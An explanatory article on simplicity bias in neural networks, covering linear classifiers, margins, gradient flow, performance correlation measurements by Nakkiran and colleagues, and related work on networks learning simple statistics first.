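# Why neural networks learn linear classifiers first, and how changes to the data can spoil the result

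## What do linear classifier, gradient flow and margin mean?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones that fit the data as well or better. The best-studied case in neural networks concerns linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* that a linear classifier accounts for almost all of a network's performance early in training, even though the network can represent far more complex functions. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* that on certain data a small network is still linear when training ends. They also proved that adding three data points can cause such a network to learn a linear boundary with a poor margin, a standard measure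 of classifiers.

### Linear classifiers and two-layer networks

In binary classification, every example has an input x, which is a list of d numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and a label y, which is +1 or −1. A model computes a number f(x) from the input, and the sign of that number is its prediction. The inputs for which f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary.

A linear classifier has a hyperplane as its decision boundary, which is a line for two-dimensional inputs and a plane for three-dimensional ones. The simplest linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x, where w is a list of d weights and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Its boundary passes through the origin at right angles to w. Adding a constant entry to every input allows boundaries that don't pass through the origin. A dataset is linearly separable if some w puts every example on its correct side, so that y(w·x)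 is positive for every input x with label y.

The function w·x is also linear in a stronger sense, because its output changes in proportion to the input. A classifier can have a flat boundary without this property, and two-layer networks supply the example. Such a network computes

f(x) = Σ a_k φ(w_k·x),

where the sum runs over m neurons. Neuron k has a list of incoming weights w_k and one outgoing weight a_k, and φ is a fixed function, the activation. Without φ the whole sum would collapse into a single linear function, so anything more complicated that the network can do comes from the bend in φ. The common ReLU activation returns z when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Leaky ReLU returns αz instead of 0 for negative z, with α between 0 and 1.

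A single Leaky ReLU neuron is a linear classifier but not a linear function. If α = 1/2 and the outgoing weight is 1, the neuron's output has the same sign as w·x, because φ never changes the sign of its argument. The boundary is therefore the hyperplane w·x = 0. The output has a kink there, so it is not linear. The neuron returns 2 when w·x = 2 but −1 when w·x = −2, whereas a linear function would return −2.

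Adding a second neuron with the signs of all its weights reversed removes the kink. Together the two neurons compute φ(z) − φ(−z), with z = w·x. This is z + αz for positive z and αz + z for negative z. Both equal (1 + α)z, which is linear in the input. Lyu and colleagues rely heavily on this identity. They also call a network a "linear classifier" if its decision boundary is linear, even when its output is not. This is the case in their result on the three added points, where the network ends up computing the function of a single kinked neuron.

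### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The usual choice in this literature is the logistic loss, which for one example equals ln(1 + e^(−q)). Here q = y·f(x) is the network's output, with its sign set so that q is positive when the classification is correct. The loss is about 2.13 at q = −2, 0.69 at q = 0 and 0.13 at q = 2. It keeps falling as q grows but never reaches zero, so even when the network classifies every example correctly, larger outputs can still lower the loss.

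Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the direction from a few randomly chosen examples at each step, which takes much less computation. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero. The weights then follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together and L for the average loss, so the whole path of training can be analyzed with calculus.

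Experimenters use SGD and theorists mostly use gradient flow, so proofs and measurements in this field seldom concern exactly the same procedure. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) notes that many of the results carry over to gradient descent and SGD. Some need extra assumptions to do so. For example, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) covers ReLU networks under gradient flow, but its theorem for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU networks because ReLU has a kink.

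### Small initialization and the lazy regime

Training starts from weights that are usually random, and their size strongly affects what the network learns. With small initialization, the weights start so close to zero that the network's first outputs are negligible, and its neurons must change direction to learn. In the lazy regime, the opposite extreme, the weights barely move during training, so the network behaves like a fixed kernel method, which compares inputs by a similarity measure chosen in advance. Large starting weights can produce this regime, and so can standard initialization in a very wide network. It is also called the NTK regime, after the neural tangent kernel, the similarity measure it uses.

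In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) compared the two by training a "student" network with 20 neurons to reproduce the outputs of a two-layer ReLU "teacher" network with three neurons, using 15 examples. When the student's starting weights were small, its neurons moved until they pointed along the teacher's three directions. When the starting weights were large, the neurons hardly moved, but the student still fitted the 15 examples almost perfectly. In a 100-dimensional version with 1,000 examples, the student's error on new inputs grew as the starting weights grew.

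Chizat and colleagues also found a gap in image recognition. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with normal training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. A lack of learned features doesn't explain the whole gap, because the lazy network reached only 61.0% accuracy on its own training images. They attribute this low training accuracy to a badly conditioned optimization problem.

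A lazy network need not be a linear classifier. Writers often say that it "behaves like a linear model", which is true of how its output depends on the weights, but the output can still depend on the input x in a very nonlinear way. A network's first outputs also aren't enough to tell whether its training is lazy. Large weights can cancel in pairs to give an initial output of exactly zero, which is how Chizat and colleagues set up several of their lazy networks. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) points out that small outputs do not by themselves imply lazy training.

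Under small initialization, the weights stay small for a while early in training, but their directions settle, as Kumar and Haupt (2025) describe in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) reports the same order in experiments with SGD, where the neurons lined up before the network fitted its data in all 20 runs at each of three network widths. Neurons that point in the same direction act like a single neuron, so a network with hundreds of them can start out computing a function that two neurons could have computed. This makes small initialization the natural setting in which to look for simplicity bias.

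Lyu and colleagues ran their experiments at one thousandth of a standard starting scale, and their theorems assume only that the scale is "sufficiently small". Nakkiran and colleagues used an ordinary scheme at its ordinary scale. The measured networks and the analysed ones thus start at different scales, so agreement between them has to be shown case by case.

### The margin of a linear classifier

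Many different hyperplanes can separate the same data, and one way to rank them is by margin, the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest data point. In three points taken from a larger example by Lyu and colleagues, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have label +1, and (−1, 0) has label −1. The vertical axis separates the classes and is at distance 1 from each point. After a 30-degree turn about the origin, the line still separates the classes, but one of the positive points is only 0.37 away. Any turn of less than 45 degrees gives a separator, so there are infinitely many, and the vertical axis has the largest margin.

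That distance is the margin. When w has length 1, the margin equals the smallest value of y(w·x) over the training set. The max-margin linear separator, written w*, is the w of length 1 that makes the margin as large as possible. In the example, w* = (1, 0).

Gradient descent on a plain linear model finds the direction of w* even though the training objective doesn't specify it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that with logistic loss on separable data, the direction of w converges to that of w*. The length of w grows without limit, because larger outputs always lower the loss. This growth also explains why w converges to that direction. If w has length 10, an example at distance 1 from the boundary contributes a loss of about e^(−10), and one at distance 2 only about e^(−20), so nearly all of the gradient comes from the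 examples closest to the boundary.

Convergence is extremely slow. According to Vardi, the gap between the current direction and w* generally shrinks in proportion to 1/log T after T steps, so halving the gap means going from T steps to roughly T². A true statement about the limit of training can therefore describe a point that no practical run gets near.

### The normalized margin of a network

For a network the natural starting point is the smallest correct-side output, q_min, which is the lowest value of y·f(x) over the training set. On its own this number is useless for comparing networks, because scaling up the weights raises it without changing a single prediction. Suppose all the weights of a two-layer network double. Each neuron then computes 2a_k φ(2w_k·x), and since φ(2z) = 2φ(z) for both ReLU and Leaky ReLU, this equals 4a_k φ(w_k·x). The output has quadrupled. The norm ‖θ‖, the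 length of the list of all weights, has only doubled, but its square has quadrupled too. The ratio

normalized margin = q_min / ‖θ‖²

is therefore the same before and after. Dividing by ‖θ‖ alone would still reward large weights, and dividing by the cube would punish them. A network whose output grows as the L-th power of a common scaling of its weights is homogeneous of degree L, and Lyu and Li divide by ‖θ‖^L in general. For fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added inside the neurons), L is the number of layers.

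The three points from before show how the normalized margin differs from plain distance. With α = 1/2 again, a pair of opposite neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and outgoing weights 1 and −1 computes 1.5 times the first coordinate, so every point gets an output of size 1.5 with the correct sign. The squared norm is 4, so the normalized margin is 0.375. Without the second neuron, the two positive points get an output of 1, but the negative point falls where the activation has slope 1/2, so its output has the correct sign but a size of only 0.5. The squared norm is now 2, so the normalized margin is 0.25. Both networks have the same boundary, the vertical axis that w* picks out, but the second has only two thirds of the first's normalized margin.

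Lyu and Li proved that gradient flow raises the normalized margin. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a slightly smoothed version of this margin never decreases. The weights end up in a KKT-margin direction, which meets the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin but need not maximize it. Theorists care about the margin because learning theory can use a classifier's margin on the training data to bound its error on new data. These bounds are well established for linear classifiers, but Vardi considers it unclear how tight they are for neural networks.

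### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A linear classifier explains a network's early performance when, on data like the training data, somebody who already knows the linear classifier's predictions learns almost nothing more about the labels from the network's. This doesn't imply anything about the shape of the network's boundary. Nakkiran and colleagues make this point explicitly and illustrate it with a three-layer network trained on data spread out essentially along a single line, with labels from a linear rule and 10% of them wrong. After a few hundred steps of SGD, the network agreed closely with a linear classifier where the data lay, but its boundary was strongly curved elsewhere.

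The final classifier is linear if its entire decision boundary is linear at the end of training. A network that agrees with a linear classifier early in training may not end up linear. In the image tasks of Nakkiran and colleagues, the networks went on to learn nonlinear rules once a linear rule could no longer improve their performance.

The strongest claim is that the final classifier has the largest normalized margin of any function the network can represent, whereas w* is only the best of the linear ones. Lyu and colleagues show that on a symmetric dataset, which contains −x with the opposite label whenever it contains x, any network with the largest normalized margin computes a linear function. Without symmetry, a curved boundary may have a larger margin. One of their examples has two rows of positive points, one high and one low, that begin just to the right of the vertical axis, and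 a single row of negative points at middle height on the left. A straight boundary has to pass through a narrow gap close to the positive points, but a bent one can go around the negative row and stay much farther from the points. Their theory predicts that gradient flow from small initialization still converges to the straight boundary. Adding three suitable points to any linearly separable dataset leads to the same outcome. Training is biased toward linear classifiers on both the symmetric and the altered data, but this bias leads to the largest margin only on the symmetric data.

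## How was it shown that networks learn a nearly linear classifier first?

Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether a network starts out linear. A network that classifies 75% of images correctly may make nearly the same predictions as a linear classifier with the same accuracy, or it may have learned a different rule that is right equally often. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined a measure of how much of one classifier's success another classifier explains, and tracked it throughout training. Researchers already suspected that SGD favours nearly linear functions. The paper's meta-reviewer called this "folklore knowledge" and credited Nakkiran and colleagues with formalizing it. The NeurIPS conference proceedings page lists Dimitris Kalimeris as first author, so the paper may also be cited as Kalimeris et al. (2019).

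### Performance correlation

The measure builds on entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome. If two labels are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the label of a random input. Seeing a classifier's prediction reduces the uncertainty, and the size of the reduction is the mutual information between prediction and label:

I(F;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|F).

Here Y is the label and F is the network's prediction, taken as one of the two classes and not as a number. H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and H(Y|F) is the entropy that remains for somebody who has seen F. When the labels are balanced and the classifier is equally accurate on both, the mutual information depends only on the accuracy a:

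I(F;Y) = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

This gives 0 bits at 50% accuracy, 0.19 at 75%, 0.53 at 90% and 1 at 100%.

Now let L be a linear classifier's prediction for the same input. The conditional mutual information I(F;Y|L) = H(Y|L) − H(Y|F,L) is the further reduction in uncertainty that F brings to somebody who has already seen L. It is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier leaves unexplained. Subtracting it from the total leaves the explained part, which Nakkiran and colleagues call the performance correlation:

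μ_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

Dividing μ_Y(F;L) by I(F;Y) gives the explained share. The measure depends only on predictions for inputs drawn from the data distribution, so the network's behaviour elsewhere does not affect it.

The measure can distinguish between two networks of equal accuracy. Suppose, for example, that the labels are balanced and L is correct on 80% of inputs. The first network copies L's predictions but flips one in ten at random. It is correct when L is correct and no flip occurs (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), and when L is wrong and a flip corrects it (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). Its accuracy is therefore 74%, which corresponds to 0.173 bits of information about the label. Once L's prediction is known, the network's output gives no further information about the label, because it differs from L only by random flips. So I(F;Y|L) = 0, and L explains all 0.173 bits.

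The second network is also 74% accurate, but its errors are independent of L's errors. The conference version by Nakkiran and colleagues has an equivalent formula that makes this case easy to calculate:

μ_Y(F;L) = I(F;L) − I(F;L|Y).

If the errors are independent, the last term is zero. The two classifiers agree when both are correct or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64.4% of inputs. This agreement corresponds to 0.061 bits, so L explains a share of 0.061/0.173, or about 0.35.

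The share is well above zero even though the errors are unrelated, because two classifiers that are both usually correct must often agree. A sizeable share is therefore weak evidence without a baseline for comparison.

A reviewer asked Nakkiran and colleagues why they didn't simply use I(F;L), the mutual information between the two sets of predictions. This measure would make the first network in the example look like a mediocre match for L, even though everything the network has learned about the labels comes from L. The network agrees with L on 90% of inputs, which gives I(F;L) = 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. Nakkiran and colleagues added a similar example of a noisy linear classifier to the conference version of the paper.

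The same reviewer asked whether the μ curve would look the same if the network first learned to classify exactly those inputs that the linear classifier L gets wrong. It would not. If L is 80% accurate and the network is correct on L's mistakes but guesses on everything else, the network is 60% accurate, and its predictions give 0.03 bits of information about the label. Once L's predictions are known, however, the network's predictions add 0.17 bits, because whenever the two agree, both are correct. The performance correlation μ is then about −0.14. Nakkiran and colleagues mention that μ can be negative but show that it isn't under mild conditions, for example when both classifiers are accurate enough. After the rebuttal, the reviewer accepted the measure but still doubted that the observations made with it were new, since earlier work had found that networks learn slowly varying functions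 first.

### The two claims and the experiments

Let F_t be the network's predictions after t steps of SGD. Nakkiran and colleagues' first claim is that there is a linear classifier L and a step T₀ such that μ_Y(F_t;L) ≈ I(F_t;Y) at every step up to T₀, which means that L explains almost everything the network has learned so far. This phase lasts until step T₀, when the network is about as good as L, so I(F_t;Y) ≈ I(L;Y).

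Their second claim is that the performance correlation stays near I(L;Y) after T₀, even if training continues until the network fits every training example. They make both claims for "natural settings", meaning the kinds of architectures, starting weights and data that practitioners use.

Neither claim had to be true, because a network can represent both linear and nonlinear functions and could have learned both at once. In that case, I(F_t;Y|L), the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier doesn't explain, would have grown from the first training steps.

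Nakkiran and colleagues tested the claims on four two-class tasks. In one, the network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Two others used CIFAR-10 images. The first was to tell four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle, which the paper calls objects. The second was to tell the first five classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer) from the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). This split has no obvious meaning, and linear classifiers do badly on it.

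The fourth task was artificial. Each input was a list of 100 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the label was the sign of w·x + sin(w′·x), where w and w′ are perpendicular directions. The label depends on a linear term, which a linear classifier can learn, and a sine term, which it can't.

For the image tasks, they trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. It had four convolutional layers with 32 filters each, followed by two ordinary layers of 2,000 neurons. For the artificial task, they used a fully connected network with two layers of 256 ReLU neurons. The learning rate, which sets the size of the SGD steps, was 0.001 for the convolutional networks and 0.01 for the fully connected one. They kept both rates fairly small to observe the early phase of training more closely. They left out regularization such as weight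 decay so that it could not cause any preference for simple functions. They ran every experiment ten times from different random starting weights.

They estimated the information quantities by counting how often each combination of F, L and Y occurred on the test set. Each variable has two possible values, so there are only eight combinations, and the estimate is practical even for inputs with thousands of pixels.

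### How much the linear classifier explained

A share of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline, so Nakkiran and colleagues also calculated the share for a "null model". This classifier gives the true label with probability p and guesses otherwise, with p chosen to make it exactly as informative as L. Because its mistakes are random, it shows how large the share would be if the network and L had nothing in common except being correct fairly often.

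The table gives both shares at step T₀, the end of the linear phase. The third column is the linear accuracy converted into bits with the formula for balanced labels.

| Task | Best linear accuracy (approx.) | Information at that accuracy | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by null model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0–4 against 5–9 | 87% | 0.44 bits | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.80 | 0.31 |
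| CIFAR-10, first five against last five | 58% | 0.02 bits | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 100-dimensional sinusoid | 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The paper's main text gives 0.80 and 0.31 for the first-five-against-last-five task, but its appendix table lists them under animals against objects. The appendix must be right, because if two classifiers are each 58% accurate and make independent errors, one explains only about 0.03 of the other's information. That fits the 0.02 in the appendix and rules out 0.31. The same calculation at 87% accuracy gives 0.52, the appendix's value for MNIST.

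In every task, the linear classifier explained far more of the network's performance than the null model did. The network had therefore learned much of what the linear classifier had learned, rather than just performing equally well. The difference is smallest on MNIST, where a classifier with random errors would explain about half of the network's performance.

But L left between 20% and 26% of the network's information about the label unexplained at T₀. Nakkiran and colleagues write that conditioning on L removes all of this information in the initial phase. They also describe the separation between phases as "relatively clean (though not perfect)", which fits the numbers better.

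Since μ is symmetric, it also equals I(L;Y) − I(L;Y|F). At T₀ the network and the linear classifier are equally informative about Y, so each must lack the same amount of the other's information about Y. On MNIST, about a fifth of what the network had learned was missing from the linear classifier, and the same share of what the linear classifier had learned was missing from the network. Taken at face value, this means the network had begun to learn something nonlinear before it had finished learning the linear part.

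For three of the tasks, Nakkiran and colleagues obtained L by training a linear classifier on the true labels. Some of the gap may exist because the network was closer to another linear classifier that works almost as well as L.

For the first-five-against-last-five task, they did look for the linear classifier closest to the network, because many different linear classifiers reach about 58% and no single one was best to compare it with. They recorded the network's predictions on the training images at step T₀ and trained a linear classifier to reproduce them. This makes 0.74 against 0.02 less impressive than it looks, because they fitted only one of the two competitors to the network. A fairer baseline would have been a linear classifier fitted in the same way to some nonlinear classifier with 58% accuracy. The result is still informative, because they did the fitting on training images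 but measured the share on test images, and most nonlinear functions have no linear classifier that imitates them well.

None of this requires the network's decision boundary to be flat, as the earlier example with data along a single line showed. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on data spread across the plane in all directions, again with labels from a linear rule and 10% of them wrong. The boundary itself became more linear early in training, before the network started to fit the wrong labels. In a similar experiment with a wavy rule, the boundary was also almost straight at first. So the boundary seems to straighten where there is data to constrain it.

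### How large the linear phase is

The first claim is only about the order in which a network learns. On the task of separating the first five classes from the last five, the linear phase ends at about 58% accuracy, or 0.02 bits of information. An 18-layer network that Nakkiran and colleagues trained on the same task reached over 90%, or at least 0.53 bits. Linear learning can thus account for less than 4% of the information that a good network eventually acquires.

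The fraction is larger when measured by accuracy, where 58% covers 8 of the 40 percentage points between guessing and 90%. Information grows very slowly near 50% accuracy because a classifier that barely beats guessing removes almost none of the uncertainty. By either measure, most of the learning on this task happens after the linear phase. On MNIST, by contrast, the best linear classifier already provides 0.44 bits out of at most 1.

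### From linear to more complex classifiers

Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that the linear phase is only the first of many, and that later learning also goes from simple to complex. They propose that there is a sequence of increasingly complex classifiers G₁, G₂, … and a corresponding sequence of times T₁, T₂, …. Up to time Tᵢ, classifier Gᵢ explains almost all of the network's performance. After that, the part explained by Gᵢ levels off at I(Gᵢ;Y) while the network keeps learning.

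They tested this on the task where linear classifiers fail. They used the 18-layer residual network, which has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers, and replaced the linear classifier with convolutional networks of 2, 4 and 6 layers. Training differed slightly from the earlier experiments because all the networks used SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

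The three curves roughly matched the conjecture. Each started close to the network's total information and then levelled off, the 2-layer curve first. At the end of their phases, the 2-, 4- and 6-layer networks explained 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 of the large network's information. Null models of the same accuracy explained 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40.

The advantage over the null model therefore shrank from 0.48 to 0.32 as the simple models became deeper. Part of the drop follows from the deeper models' higher accuracy, which raises the baseline. But Nakkiran and colleagues also found that the phases were less distinct for the 4- and 6-layer networks, and they suggest two reasons. One is that they trained the small networks to imitate the large network's final predictions, and this may not produce the small network that best explains the large network's earlier predictions. The other is that the number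 of layers may be a poor measure of simplicity.

The second reason is that the conjecture requires the classifiers to become more complex "under some measure of complexity" but doesn't name the measure. *Do Neural Networks Generalize from Self-Averaging Sub-classifiers in the Same Way* (2023), which applies performance correlation to boosted classifiers (combinations of many weak ones), criticizes the conjecture for this omission. Without a specified measure, the conjecture is hard to refute, since one could always look for another. This problem doesn't arise for the linear phase, because linear classifiers are an obvious choice for the simplest class. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) doesn't rank functions by complexity and instead examines which statistics of the data the network uses at each stage.

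### Does the network keep the linear classifier?

The second claim, retention, matters because a network with more parameters than examples can fit its training data in many ways, some of which fail completely on new data. If the network first learns a linear classifier that generalizes and then keeps what it learned, this explains at least part of why it does well on new data.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that the performance correlation levelled off near I(L;Y) after T₀, as the claim predicts. Meanwhile, I(F_t;Y|L) rose because the network was learning things the linear classifier could not express. In the last phase, the network fit the remaining training examples. Its test accuracy hardly changed, and the performance correlation stayed the same.

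The network retains the information in the linear classifier's predictions, but the function it computes can still be very nonlinear. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) summarizes the finding as a linear model "retained even to convergence", which suggests more than was shown.

A perfect classifier retains all the information about the label that any other classifier has. Its output is the true label, so no other prediction can add anything, and I(L;Y|F) = 0 whatever L is. A classifier that is accurate but imperfect can also retain much of this information. For example, a network with 90% accuracy would contain 63% of the information in a linear classifier with 75% accuracy, even if their errors were independent. A flat μ curve is therefore strong evidence of retention when the network's accuracy is moderate, but much weaker evidence when the network is nearly perfect.

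### A proof for linear models

Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that a version of retention holds in a simplified setting, where the model being trained is linear. Each input has d coordinates. The first equals the label, +1 or −1, except in a fraction p of examples, where its sign is reversed. One of the remaining coordinates, chosen at random independently of the label, equals 1, and the rest of them are 0.

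The number of training examples is much smaller than the square root of d, so probably no two examples share the same extra coordinate. A model could therefore memorize each example by its extra coordinate, without using the first coordinate. It would have perfect training accuracy but do no better than guessing on new inputs.

According to the theorem, SGD avoids such solutions if the starting weight on the first coordinate is not too negative and every other starting weight is smaller in absolute value than 1 − 2p by some fixed amount. Under these conditions, with high probability, training accuracy approaches 100% and accuracy on new data approaches 1 − p, which is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the first coordinate. The loss is the squared error, which is zero when y(w·x) = 1 for every example.

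When p = 0.1 and all weights start at zero, the weight on the first coordinate approaches 1 − 2p = 0.8. For an ordinary example, this contributes 0.8 toward the target of 1, so the example's private weight only has to grow to a size of 0.2. For an example with a reversed first coordinate, the contribution is −0.8, so the private weight has to grow to a size of 1.8, at which point the model has memorized the noisy examples.

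This does no harm on new inputs, because their extra coordinates are almost always ones that no training example used. SGD changes the weights only by adding multiples of training examples, so the weights on unused coordinates keep their starting value of zero. The first coordinate alone then determines the prediction, which is correct 90% of the time. The condition on the starting weights is needed because an unused coordinate adds its starting weight to the output, and a weight larger than 0.8 could outweigh the first coordinate.

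The proof is mainly useful as a clear illustration of how a model can overfit without losing a good simple rule. It doesn't show that a neural network retains a linear classifier while it learns a nonlinear one, since every function in this setting is linear. The "simple" classifier is simple only in that it uses a single coordinate. One reviewer of Nakkiran and colleagues' paper called the theorem "only a toy example" with little relevance to the rest of the work.

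A similar condition on the starting weights applies to networks. Nakkiran and colleagues prepared two versions of a three-layer network, using two-dimensional data whose labels followed a linear rule, except for 10% that were wrong. They trained the first version for 100 steps of SGD from random weights, and the second to fit the training data together with extra, randomly labelled points. Both classified 88% of the training set correctly. When they trained the second version further, it fitted the training data, but its accuracy on new data didn't improve.

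Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that the pattern requires SGD and starting weights that are random, or at least not pathological. Another reviewer asked what else it requires, and suggested plotting the same μ curves for bad starting weights, other optimizers and unusual parameterizations, where the pattern might break. The experiments establish the order of learning under ordinary conditions but not the cause of linear learning, which Nakkiran and colleagues list as their first open question.

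## Does the linear-first order hold for other data and architectures?

Nakkiran and colleagues measured the linear phase on two-class tasks. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of next words, and an image generator doesn't classify anything, so in these settings it isn't obvious which function counts as the simplest. Researchers have instead tracked related kinds of simplicity, such as word patterns of increasing length or outputs that ignore the input. Some of this work is relevant to linearity, but much of it shows only that networks learn certain simple statistics before complicated ones.

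### Before the linear phase

Before it learns anything about its inputs, a network can reduce its loss by matching its outputs to how common each label is. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that several kinds of network do this first. The optimal constant solution is the single output that gives the lowest loss when a network produces it for every input. For squared error, it is the average label, so if 90% of the labels are +1 and 10% are −1, it is 0.8.

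Bias terms push training toward this solution. This is easiest to see with a bias b added to the network's output. While all the weights are tiny, the output is roughly b, and gradient flow changes b at a rate proportional to the average label minus b. In the example, b begins climbing toward 0.8 immediately, even if it is initialized at zero. The weights of a two-layer network change much more slowly at this stage, because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's tiny weights as a factor.

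A bias term in the first layer works less directly. It is equivalent to adding an entry that equals 1 to every input, so all the examples have something in common. Rubruck and colleagues analysed this case in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. Such a network learns pairs of input and output patterns, starting with the most strongly correlated pairs. The extra entry strengthens the pair that links the average input to the average output. Rubruck and colleagues proved that this pair is the strongest for data with enough symmetry, so the network learns it first.

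One test of the prediction used a task in which each of eight inputs had three correct labels. The labels formed a hierarchy, with those shared by the most inputs at the top. Linear networks with bias terms and convolutional networks trained on images of digits at first gave nearly the same output for every input, and this output came close to the average label before the networks began to tell the inputs apart. Linear networks without bias terms skipped this phase.

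Convolutional networks went through the constant phase even without bias terms, apparently because handwritten digits overlap, and what they share can play the same role as an input entry that always equals 1. To check this explanation, Rubruck and colleagues gave each class of digits its own part of a larger image, which removed all correlation between classes. The networks then no longer moved toward the constant solution. Either the architecture or the data can therefore produce the constant phase.

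Ten people learned the same task over three days, with planets as inputs and plants as labels. They chose three plants on each trial and received full feedback. Early on, they became worse at rejecting the wrong plants at the top level of the hierarchy, meaning they chose the most common labels too readily. The linear and convolutional networks made the same mistake. A second group of 46 people recruited online learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. The comparison is only qualitative, and Rubruck and colleagues can't tell whether the human bias comes from the learner or from similarities between the stimuli.

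The constant phase is compatible with the linear phase that Nakkiran and colleagues found. Their method could not have detected a constant phase, because a constant prediction carries no information about the label, which makes I(F;Y) and the performance correlation both zero. In a balanced task with labels +1 and −1, the average label is zero, so a network with small initialization is already at the constant solution when training starts. When labels are unbalanced, the network learns a constant first and then a linear function.

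### Class means and linear rules

The distributional simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to use simple statistics of their inputs before complicated ones. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt proposed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that a network first uses the mean of each class, such as the average brightness of each pixel across pictures of airplanes. It would then use covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and after those, higher-order statistics, such as patterns across three or more pixels.

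Class means correspond to a linear rule because the natural way to use them is to assign each input to the class with the nearer mean. Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the two means. The difference between the squared distances is

‖x − μ₋‖² − ‖x − μ₊‖² = 2(μ₊ − μ₋)·x + constant.

The terms in ‖x‖² cancel, so the boundary is a hyperplane at right angles to μ₊ − μ₋.

Gradient descent on a single neuron starts in the same direction. While the weights are near zero, the output barely depends on the input, so an example x with label y pushes the weights in the direction of yx. If the classes are equally common and the data are centred on zero, the average push is half the difference between the class means, (μ₊ − μ₋)/2. Refinetti and colleagues derived this as the first stage of training. In the second stage, the neuron approaches Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that also accounts for the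 spread of the data. In the third stage, fourth-order statistics improve the direction further.

A small example shows how much the second stage can improve accuracy. Suppose both classes are normally distributed, with means (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and standard deviations of 1 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second. A linear classifier based only on the class means has weights w = (1, 1) and classifies 74% of inputs correctly. Fisher's discriminant, which is also linear, gives less weight to the noisier second coordinate, with w = (1, 1/9), and classifies 85% correctly.

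The neuron's boundary stays straight through all three stages, so a learner can use increasingly complicated statistics without learning a nonlinear function. But covariances can also lead to a curved boundary. If one class forms a tight cluster and the other a wide cloud around the same centre, the means are identical, and a good classifier has to draw a closed curve around the cluster. So a network that has moved from using means to using covariances may or may not still be linear. Refinetti and colleagues write that the two kinds of simplicity are related, "but one doesn't imply the other directly".

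### Copies of a dataset with simpler statistics

For deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues ran an experiment instead of a calculation. They made several artificial copies of CIFAR-10 that matched its statistics with increasing accuracy. For one copy, they fitted a normal distribution to each of the ten classes, matching only its mean and covariance. They made two other copies with image generators, which also reproduced some of the higher-order statistics. They trained the same network on the real images and on each copy, starting from the same weights each time, and tested every trained network on real images.

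For about the first 50 steps, an 18-layer residual network trained on the normal distributions classified real images as accurately as one trained on real images, so anything beyond means and covariances made no measurable difference to accuracy during that period. The match lasted for about 1,000 steps with the copy from the weaker generator and about 2,000 with the copy from the stronger one.

The same order appeared in a two-layer network, in two other convolutional networks and in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It also appeared in a residual network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. That network's starting weights were large and strongly correlated, so small random weights can't be the only cause of the order.

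The experiment doesn't test linearity, because a network trained on normal distributions with different covariances can learn a curved boundary. It also compares the networks only by accuracy, not by performance correlation.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks only on real images and varying the test data. If a network relies only on means and covariances, it should still recognize a class from images that preserve only those statistics. It should also mistake one class for another when images of the first are altered to have the means and covariances of the second.

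For the first test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that had the right low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible ("maximum entropy"). Choosing each pixel independently from the values it takes in a class preserves the means but destroys the relations between pixels. Sampling from a normal distribution preserves the means and covariances but can produce impossible brightness values, so they developed a way to generate images within the permitted range. They also used it to match third-order statistics.

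For the second test, they edited real images as little as possible. One of the methods was the map

T(x) = A(x − m_P) + m_Q,

where m_P is the mean of the original class P and m_Q the mean of the target class Q. The matrix A turns the covariance of P into that of Q. Among all maps that achieve this, T moves the images by the smallest average squared distance.

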